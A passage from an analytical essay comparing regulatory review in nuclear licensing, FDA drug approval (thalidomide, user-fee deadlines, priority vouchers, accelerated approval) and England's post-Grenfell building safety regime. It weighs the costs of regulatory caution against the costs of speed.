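The NRC's leaders say they have sped up reviews without weakening them. The hearing rule doesn't change the safety standards for applicants, and applicants who use test data from military or Energy Department reactors must still show that their own plant complies. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 report, finds real gains in efficiency but warns that further changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence.

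Many former officials think the NRC's independence has already begun to erode. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, before the end of his term. Former commissioners Burns and Ostendorff wrote in a joint letter with others that the president had made none of the findings the law requires, such as neglect of duty. Gardner reported for Reuters that nearly 30 former NRC officials and employees condemned the dismissal. Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025) write in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* that Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from the AEC's promotion of nuclear power. Energy Department officials now sit on a board that steers the NRC's reforms, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. The White House replied that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades. NRC chairman Ho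 Nieh argued in Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, that growing demand for power requires regulators to act faster.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, first warned about core melting in the 1960s. In November 2026 the NRC announced it would limit the committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. Core melting would surely count as significant today, but the committee can't find unexpected problems in designs it doesn't review.

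The number of simultaneous changes is also a concern. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, including a proposal to remove the ALARA requirements. It asked whether the NRC had properly assessed their cumulative effect on safety. That assessment is important because safeguards that look unnecessary one by one may matter a great deal together. The agency also needs people who can do it, but FedScoop reported high attrition and growing workloads in May. GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received a year earlier.

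It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews are as thorough as the old ones. Better management and weaker scrutiny would both produce early permits. Researchers could compare how many design changes reviewers required before and after 2025, and how often staff objections changed a decision. The operating licences will be a harder test, since reviewers will be assessing complete plants on which the owners have already spent most of the money.

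### Why requirements rise more easily than they fall

Requirements are easier to add than to remove, because an official can justify a new one with a plausible accident it would prevent, but has to persuade people that nothing will go wrong without an old one. In 1990 the NRC proposed allowing itself to exempt materials from regulation if they exposed a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, a hundredth of the public exposure limit it was then adopting. At public meetings people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the plan. Companies that already comply with an old rule also have less reason to fight it than newcomers do, and firms that never applied for a license are unlikely to attend a meeting to object.

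The first of three remedies regulators have tried is a cost test for new requirements. Since 1985 the NRC has generally had to show that a change it imposes on an existing plant, or on one under construction, would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. The test doesn't apply to changes needed for adequate protection, an exception that is sensible but tempting to stretch. The test came too late for most of the plants that were under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

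Another remedy is to fix the rules when construction starts, as the combined licence largely did. Trump's 2025 order also told the NRC to set clearer limits on changes during construction. This approach needs an exception for serious dangers, since the problems revealed by the cooling tests of 1970 and 1971 could not have waited for the next generation of plants. It will also fail if the builder hasn't finished the design.

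The third is to review old rules on a schedule. In April 2025 Trump ordered several energy regulators, including the NRC, to put expiry dates on some of their regulations unless they decided to extend them. An expiry date forces a decision, but an overworked agency could let a useful rule lapse or renew every rule without reading it. Reviewing all the rules that guard against the same accident together, and keeping each one until the review is finished, would be safer. In the example of the five safeguards, assessing them together shows that three is the best number, whereas assessing them one at a time leads to keeping or removing all five.

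## Drug review: blame, deadlines and safety

Reactor regulators could always name an accident that one more requirement might prevent. Drug reviewers at the FDA face similar pressure to be cautious, but they have approved well over a thousand new medicines, and doctors record what happens to many of the patients who take them. Researchers can therefore say more about the harm that both caution and speed cause in drug review.

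### Two mistakes and who notices them

A reviewer can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by refusing or delaying one that does more good than harm. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that excessive strictness may also leave patients with fewer new drugs over time, because companies develop fewer.

Suppose 200,000 people a year have a certain kind of heart attack, and 10% of them die within twelve months. A new drug would reduce that to 8%, so each year of delay leads to 4,000 more deaths. But nobody can tell which 4,000 of the year's 20,000 deaths the drug would have prevented, and the families blame the heart attack. Suppose instead that the FDA approves a drug that destroys the livers of 40 patients. Liver failure is rare in healthy adults, so doctors will probably trace it to the drug. The families can sue, and a congressional committee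 may ask the reviewer to explain the approval.

Harm from an approved drug can also be hard to trace if it looks like a common disease. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and several colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, but doctors could rarely say whether a particular patient was one of them. The injuries from thalidomide, by contrast, were unmistakable. How much blame a reviewer gets therefore depends partly on how unusual the injury is.

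### Thalidomide and the laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a reviewer who did nothing let the drug onto the market.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the safety evidence was poor and told the company its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day review period began, and Kelsey again found the application inadequate. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and she later asked whether it could harm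 a fetus. Merrell contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to babies with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug had injured about 10,000 children worldwide.

Kelsey repeatedly asked the company for more information, as California cities do to hold up housing, and in early 1961 the company could reasonably have called this obstruction. If the law had allowed only one completeness check, she would have had to refuse the drug formally, with much weaker evidence than she had a year later. It may take years to learn whether repeated requests for information were an abuse or a safeguard.

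Her delay did not protect everyone. Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as research samples, and about 20,000 patients took it. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to women who had got the drug abroad.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The amendments' new controls on drug trials addressed what had gone wrong more directly. Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application but set no penalty for missing the deadline. Reviews took about seven months on average at the end of the 1950s and more than two years by the late 1960s.

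### Fewer new drugs

American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall the 1962 amendments had caused. His model predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the drug market. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account sympathetic to Peltzman, the model matched the years before 1962 well and predicted 41 new drugs a year afterwards.

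Peltzman attributed the shortfall of 25 new drugs a year to the amendments. He also found little evidence that the share of new drugs that were ineffective had fallen, and estimated that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

The annual counts weaken this argument. New chemical entities had already fallen from about 60 in 1959 to fewer than 30 in 1962, a decline that can't be seen in Peltzman's averages. The FDA may have become stricter before the law changed, since Senate hearings on the drug industry began in 1959, but companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. FDA officials argued that important advances were arriving as often as before and that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on old ones.

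The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By the mid-1980s the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work, although it does not show how many good drugs the law kept off the market.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the effect of regulation from other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. If the British decline reflects causes common to both countries, stricter American rules might explain the remaining twofold decline in the United States. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs,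 but he seems to have blamed it for too much of the fall. According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attempts to measure overcaution met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared which drugs American and British doctors could prescribe. Of the 180 new drugs that reached either country between 1962 and 1971, 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Wardell called the difference a "drug lag". It was especially large for heart disease and high blood pressure. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drugs between 1963 and 1973, while British doctors kept getting them.

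The same article says that new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division later helped clear this backlog. Congress had not changed the standard, so part of the lag must have come from how one office applied it.

Counting drugs does not show whether patients were better off. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But it also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. In 1981 the FDA approved a related drug, timolol, for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimated that it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The main trial showing timolol's benefit had appeared only that April, so critics were too quick to treat the estimate as an admission that every earlier year of delay had caused as many deaths. Still, the example shows that a regulator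 can be right to keep out one drug while patients lose a great deal from having no substitute.

### A reputation to protect

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains the FDA's caution in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The agency is powerful partly because doctors, companies and courts trust its judgement, and its handling of thalidomide gave it a reputation for protecting the public. A bad approval damages that reputation and is hard to reverse once patients are taking the drug. A delay usually does less damage, and the agency can end it at any time. Asking for another study can therefore be safer for the FDA even when it is worse for patients.

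This account also predicts when the FDA will approve drugs faster. In 2002 Carpenter found that drugs for diseases with better-funded patient groups and more press coverage received approval sooner. People with AIDS were visible victims of delay. They were often young and could name the drugs they were waiting for. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, zidovudine, in March 1987, less than four months after the company applied. The following year more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to other drugs.

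In 2020 newspapers printed the number of Covid-19 deaths every day, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine three weeks after its makers applied. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of drug regulation, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits. But quick review was only one reason for the speed. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the trials had tens of thousands of participants.

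### How much proof a disease warrants

If the two mistakes are not equally harmful, the right level of caution should vary by disease. In a conventional trial, the FDA accepts about a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which threshold would harm patients least overall. The version published in 2019, with Isakov as a co-author, reached the same conclusion.

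A simplified form of their model is

expected harm = p·α·A + (1 − p)·β·R

where p is the chance that the drug doesn't work, α is the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and A is the harm from approving a useless drug, such as its side effects. On the other side, β is the chance of rejecting the drug if it does work, and R is the harm to patients who then go without it. For a trial of a given size, reducing α increases β. The full model also chooses the size of the trial and counts harm to the people in it.

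Suppose the drug is equally likely to work or not, and the trial is large enough to detect a working drug 80% of the time at the usual threshold. The best choice then depends on the ratio of R to A.

| Harm from rejecting a good drug, compared with approving a useless one | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a good drug |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as bad | 2.4% | 20% |
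| Equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| Five times as bad | 20% | 2.4% |

Under these assumptions, the usual 2.5% makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. That may be true for a headache pill, but it is hard to believe for a drug that treats a disease that kills most patients within a year.

Using American data on the burden of each disease, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, much looser than the FDA's usual 2.5%, because patients were so likely to die anyway. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%.

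The model's weakness is that a drug's odds of working may change with the threshold, since a lenient one would encourage companies to test weaker candidates. If 90 out of 100 candidates were useless, a 27.9% threshold would approve about 25 of them, and doctors would have to find at most ten good drugs among about 35. A higher value of p in the formula can account for this, but someone has to estimate p before companies respond to the new threshold. The FDA already takes some account of severity, for example by approving certain drugs for serious diseases before final proof.

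### Fees for reviewers

By the 1980s critics complained less about refusals than about how long the FDA took to approve drugs. In 1992 drug companies, patient groups and the agency supported a bargain that became the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and would commit to deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026.

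The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or within six months if the drug may improve on existing treatments for a serious disease. Fees pay for more than half of its drug review budget, according to *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard.

A drug does not get automatic approval when the FDA misses a deadline. But the fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and if the FDA had missed its targets, it would have trouble persuading Congress and the industry to renew the law. Reviewers' salaries depend on that renewal. Missing the 180-day limit in the 1962 law had no such consequences, and the FDA routinely missed it.

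The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency had been slower than its European counterpart but later became faster. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that over the previous decade the FDA had typically finished its first review of a new drug in 303 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency.

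### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines can also change the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992 approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimates were imprecise. The figure for withdrawals was compatible with anything from 1.3 to 27.8.

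FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that some of the researchers' data were wrong and that the agency's own records did not show a link between approval just before a deadline and more safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected errors, reran the analysis and stood by their conclusion that the link existed.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data from a longer period and again found that approvals bunched just before the deadline and were linked to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that a looming deadline may cut short the work done near the end of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and decide how doctors should manage the drug's risks. If so, the FDA could reduce the problem without moving the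 deadline by starting on the label earlier.

Deadlines also partly reverse the usual pattern of blame. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, and Congress can respond by cutting the agency's funding. The results of a poor decision may take years to appear, if anyone notices them. A reviewer whose office depends on the fees therefore has a reason to hurry that Kelsey did not.

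Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed the 2012 findings. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter in 2008.

It is hard to tell whether the deadlines cause the safety problems. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs still undecided near the deadline may be riskier. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved soon after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it. But the later drugs may have gone through another round of questions that made them safer. The bunching of approvals near the deadline is well established, but the link to safety, though plausible, rests on a small number of bad outcomes. Even if the link is real, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines could still be worth having, because patients also gain from earlier access.

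### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced much shorter reviews for selected drugs. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months. A company can qualify by addressing a public health crisis or a large unmet need, but also by making its drug in the United States or making it more affordable. The company can submit parts of its application early, and a panel of senior officials discusses the review team's recommendation. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

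By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The agency approved one of the 12, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo, 50 days after filing, when the user-fee schedule would have allowed 344, according to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026).

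The reported speed depends on when the count begins. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the vouchers, counted from the announcement of each voucher and put Foundayo at 146 days. The first seven approvals averaged 102 days by this measure, ranging from three to 189. A voucher awarded three days before approval could have saved little time. Counting from filing can also leave out some of the reviewers' work, because they may start reading before a company files everything.

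Reviewers did not approve every drug on schedule. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had postponed decisions on four voucher drugs. It delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death that the agency considered related to treatment. It also delayed bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, over doubts about the trial data and possible abuse. CSPI lists bitopertin as not approved. Two experts told Reuters that the delays were reassuring.

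Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the one-to-two-month timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. CSPI cites news reports that one FDA division had to work exclusively on bitopertin. Speeding up one company's review can therefore slow down others, in which case the total time saved is less than the time saved on the chosen drugs.

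The way the FDA chose drugs raised further doubts. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers, and the agency published its selection procedure only after awarding 18 of them. Ten of the drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. These facts don't prove favouritism, since large companies make many important drugs and were also the most likely to negotiate over prices. But Makary had valued a voucher at $100 million or more, so the FDA should be able to explain each award.

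Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this, according to McGovern. Career scientists again control the timing for the nine drugs still under review.

It is too early to judge the safety of the approved drugs. Even if companies never withdraw any of the 12, that record would be statistically compatible with a true withdrawal rate of about 20%. The drugs were also not typical. One was an old antibiotic and another was a higher dose of a medicine already on sale, so reviewers knew a good deal about both.

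### What the money and the deadlines achieved

The best evidence that faster review helped patients comes from the 1992 law. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also tried to estimate the largest plausible harm by counting the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000. This figure probably overstates the law's harm, since a slower FDA would also have approved some of those drugs, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings.

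Overall withdrawal rates suggest at most a small loss of safety. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance. Drugs approved just before deadlines could still have been less safe without this showing in the overall rates, if better-staffed reviews made the other drugs safer.

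Hiring more reviewers seems to explain most of the gain in speed. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. This fits the FDA's failure to meet its 180-day limit before 1992. The bunching shows that deadlines changed when reviewers decided, but there is much less evidence that deadlines could have cut average review times by a year without the extra staff.

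Deadlines helped the FDA pay for more reviewers, because companies accepted the fees in return for a promise of faster decisions. The vouchers brought no new fee because Congress never authorised them, so the FDA had to meet their shorter deadlines with the reviewers it already had.

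## How approval becomes a formality

The FDA approves some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients, on condition that the company finds out afterwards. If nobody enforces that condition, the approval protects patients much less than it appears to. Review can also become a formality when applicants choose and pay their own inspectors, or when there are too few qualified reviewers. England's building control system had both problems when a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Parliament then created a much stricter regime for tall buildings, which approved very few new blocks of flats for nearly two years.

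### Proof after approval

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for some drugs that treat serious diseases and seem to improve on existing treatments. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as whether a tumour shrinks, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial finds no benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

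Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the trial quickly. Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its trial. If it fails, each year of delay will have brought in another $200 million, so a year's delay is worth about $80 million to the company on average. If it passes, the delay costs little because the drug was already selling. Recruiting patients also becomes harder, since someone who can get the drug on prescription has little reason to risk a placebo. Some delays have more innocent causes, and BioPharma Dive reports that changes in standard treatment and drug ownership were among the main ones.

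*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, examined the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre had granted by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes spent an estimated $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

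The overdue drugs were only about an eighth of all accelerated approvals, although this count leaves out trials that finished late. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the approvals, with half of those withdrawals coming since January 2021. All of this happened before Congress changed the law, so the FDA could probably have removed some unproven drugs earlier.

Even a finished trial may not show that patients benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had left the market and seven were still unresolved. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. One reason is that the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial as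 well. It did so in more than half of accelerated approvals, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025).

### Makena and Aduhelm

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug the following year, but its maker contested the proposal, and the agency didn't end the approval until April 2023. By then doctors had been prescribing it for twelve years, including about four after the trial failed.

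Doubts about Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, arose before its approval. It cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, but its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. None of the 11 outside advisers who voted in 2020 accepted the more favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, using amyloid reduction as the surrogate, on the condition that the maker, Biogen, complete a confirmatory trial within about nine years. Medicare then provided a more effective check than this condition by refusing to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial before it could establish whether the drug worked.

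These cases weren't typical. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025) reviewed 24 drugs and raised concerns about three of them, Makena, Aduhelm and eteplirsen, which treats a muscle-wasting disease. According to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025), the FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers, but had handled the other 21 consistently. So the FDA doesn't seem to have rubber-stamped drugs at the initial review. It was weaker after approval, when it had to take a drug away from patients and a company that already had it.

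### What early access is worth

A patient with a fatal cancer and no good treatment may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one in five years. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia, reached patients early through this pathway. Naci and colleagues tried to measure the benefit for older Americans by studying 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2012 and 2020.

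They estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received these drugs during early access. About 45% got drugs that lengthened survival in trials, and these patients gained roughly 76,000 years of life, or about 11 months each. Another 17% of patients got drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the life gained. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The estimate doesn't subtract the harm from side effects, but it is still a serious argument for early access, since patients would have lost those years if the FDA had waited.

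Enforcing the requirement to complete confirmatory trials would preserve most of this benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished these trials sooner for cancer drugs that turned out to have larger benefits. An overdue trial is therefore some evidence that a drug is weak, and the FDA could look at drugs with overdue trials first.

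The same study found that trials finished sooner if they had started before approval. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require this. It also required companies to report their progress every six months and gave the FDA a quicker way to withdraw drugs. According to AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, the inspector general noted that both the new law and the Aduhelm episode had brought more oversight. In March 2024 Regeneron said the FDA had declined to approve its lymphoma drug odronextamab because the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients. This was a change in practice, though it also made some patients wait. It is too early to tell whether the FDA withdraws drugs faster after a failed trial, because many drugs approved since 2022 are still in confirmatory trials.

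Another option is to make approvals expire by default. In the European Union, a conditional approval for a medicine lapses after one year unless the company applies to renew it and the regulator agrees.

### Inspectors who needed customers

Before the Grenfell fire, an English developer could ask the local council to check a building against the regulations or hire a private firm, known as an approved inspector. Councils charged fees for this work too, so they competed with the firms. An inspector who demanded expensive changes risked losing the developer's next project to somebody more relaxed. In Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee said this gave inspectors a commercial incentive "not to regulate too strongly". (Bills that would let licensed private firms verify AI models have to settle the same question of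 who picks the verifier.)

The public inquiry into the fire reached a similar conclusion in its final report in September 2024. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, the industry treated building control inspectors mainly as a source of help, although their job was to enforce the rules impartially. The inquiry also criticised private inspectors' interest in winning customers and wanted the government to consider an independent national authority.

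But Grenfell Tower had a council inspector, so private competition can't fully explain what went wrong there. A refurbishment finished in 2016 covered the tower in combustible cladding, and the council certified the work. Its surveyor told the inquiry that he had been handling up to 130 projects at a time. The inquiry found that the council had not properly scrutinised the design or the choice of materials. A public inspector can still approve a dangerous building if he lacks the time, or the knowledge of cladding, to question what the builders tell him.

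In 2018 Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed the building regulations for the government, blamed ignorance of the rules, indifference to safety, confusion over who was responsible and weak enforcement. Under the old system, developers could start work before anyone had approved their plans, and an inspector might find a fault only after it had become expensive to correct. Hackitt recommended a "hard stop" before construction and said developers of tall buildings should no longer choose their regulator.

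Later events supported her on the second point. In 2024 one private inspection firm collapsed and another failed to register under the new rules, and 50 unfinished tall buildings passed to the new public regulator. The Building Safety Regulator told the Lords committee that it could not get years of construction records for them. In one newly completed building, a London Fire Brigade engineer found multiple failures in the fire safety systems during the last checks before residents moved in. The regulator chose that example, and firms that fail may have been worse than average, but the old checks were supposed to find such faults.

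### A twelve-week review that took ten months

The Building Safety Act 2022 put Hackitt's hard stop into law. Since October 2023, developers in England have needed the new regulator's approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before they start building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work to an existing one, such as replacing dangerous cladding. At Gateway 3, it checks the finished building before anyone moves in.

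By July 2025 the regulator had approved 15 of the 193 applications for new high-rise buildings filed since 2023, according to Inside Housing's *Developers must take some blame for BSR’s 30,000-home logjam, Dame Hackitt says*. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator* (2025) lists 1,947 Gateway 2 applications for all types of work since July 2024. The regulator had approved 254 and rejected 247, so it approved about half of those it decided. It had also turned away 422 as invalid, applicants had withdrawn 107, and 917 were still waiting. It had therefore approved 13% of all the applications it received, and about a quarter of those closed, including the invalid and withdrawn ones.

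Part of the delay was built into the process. For each application the regulator had to assemble a team of inspectors, fire specialists and structural engineers, most of them borrowed from councils, fire services and private firms. This took five or six weeks on average, half the period allowed for a new building. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), the regulator's chair, Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, said that only about 450 inspectors in the country had the required grade and were not in management. The median wait had reached 43 weeks nationally and 48 in London. Roe said that people had designed the process in good faith but it did not work.

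### Who caused the delays

Developers complained that they couldn't tell what the regulator wanted. One MP, in Parallel Parliament (2025), described a "computer says no" approach in which applicants had to start again if their application was invalid, and reported that someone at the regulator had asked a developer to file applications more slowly. Other applicants told the Lords committee that different review teams gave contradictory answers on similar projects. Roe replied that some of this was honest professional disagreement, since two good structural engineers can meet the same standard with different designs. He also denied that the regulator had a culture of saying no.

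The regulator blamed poor applications. It said 40% of applications failed the first check, often because they lacked basic information required by law. Some developers couldn't show how they had designed a building to avoid collapse, and some submitted computer models in which smoke flowed into the fire exits, faults that are hard to excuse as confusion over paperwork. Hackitt agreed that developers had contributed to the backlog.

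Both explanations are partly true. The regulator admits that it published guidance on applying much later than it wanted, because the detailed regulations arrived about a year late. Like the makers of flavoured e-cigarettes, developers had to prove compliance before they knew what proof would be enough. But a competent engineer should know without guidance that an escape route must not fill with smoke.

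The Lords committee reported in December 2025, after a six-month inquiry. It welcomed the regulator's creation but called the delays "unacceptable" and made 16 recommendations, according to Inside Housing's *BSR delays ‘unacceptable’ and could see government miss 1.5 million homes target*. The recommendations included clearer guidance for review teams, at least one conversation with applicants before they file, and long-term funding for training inspectors. The committee also wanted minor works, such as refitting a bathroom, to be removed from the system or processed faster. Its chair later said the regime had "overcorrected" by demanding too much of the design before construction.

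The delays harmed safety as well as housing supply. The regime was created because of a cladding fire, but it was holding up the removal of dangerous cladding from buildings where leaseholders still lived. The effect on the total supply of new homes was probably smaller than developers suggested. In August 2025 the new buildings under review contained about 37,000 homes, or 2.5% of the government's target of 1.5 million, though that figure excludes buildings that nobody proposed. The director of building safety at Clarion, the country's largest housing association, described the slow pace as another big risk in planning new projects (Building Design, *Construction director at Quintain warns investment is being redeployed away from housing*).

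### How one standard produced opposite failures

The regulator says the 2022 Act left the technical requirements for buildings largely the same and changed only how developers must prove compliance. Many of the requirements describe a result without saying how to reach it. External walls, for instance, must "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government made that standard more precise in 2018 by banning combustible materials in the walls of new tall blocks, but many other requirements still depend on an expert's judgement. If experts are scarce, much depends on whether the reviewer is more afraid of approving an unsafe building or of rejecting a safe one.

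Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance p that a proposed building is dangerous. Let B be the blame for approving a dangerous building and D the blame for holding up a sound one. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame approves if

p·B < (1 − p)·D

which is the same as p < D/(B + D). If the two kinds of blame are equal, the reviewer approves anything with less than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If blame for a bad approval is 20 times as great, the limit falls to just under 5%.

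Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed buildings are dangerous. A reviewer who can't tell which ones gives each building a 20% chance of being dangerous. This reviewer approves all 100 when the two kinds of blame are equal, and refuses all 100 when blame for a bad approval is 20 times as great. A skilled reviewer with good evidence might sort the buildings into 80 with about a 2% chance of danger and 20 with about a 90% chance, and would approve the 80 and refuse the 20 in both cases.

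This account is simpler than what happened in England, where inspectors refused some plans before the fire and the new regulator approved some. An uncertain reviewer is also more likely to ask for another document than to refuse outright. But the account helps explain how thin expertise could lead to careless approval before 2017 and long delays afterwards. It also suggests that changing how afraid reviewers are mostly exchanges one of these failures for the other. Better evidence and more skilled reviewers can reduce both.

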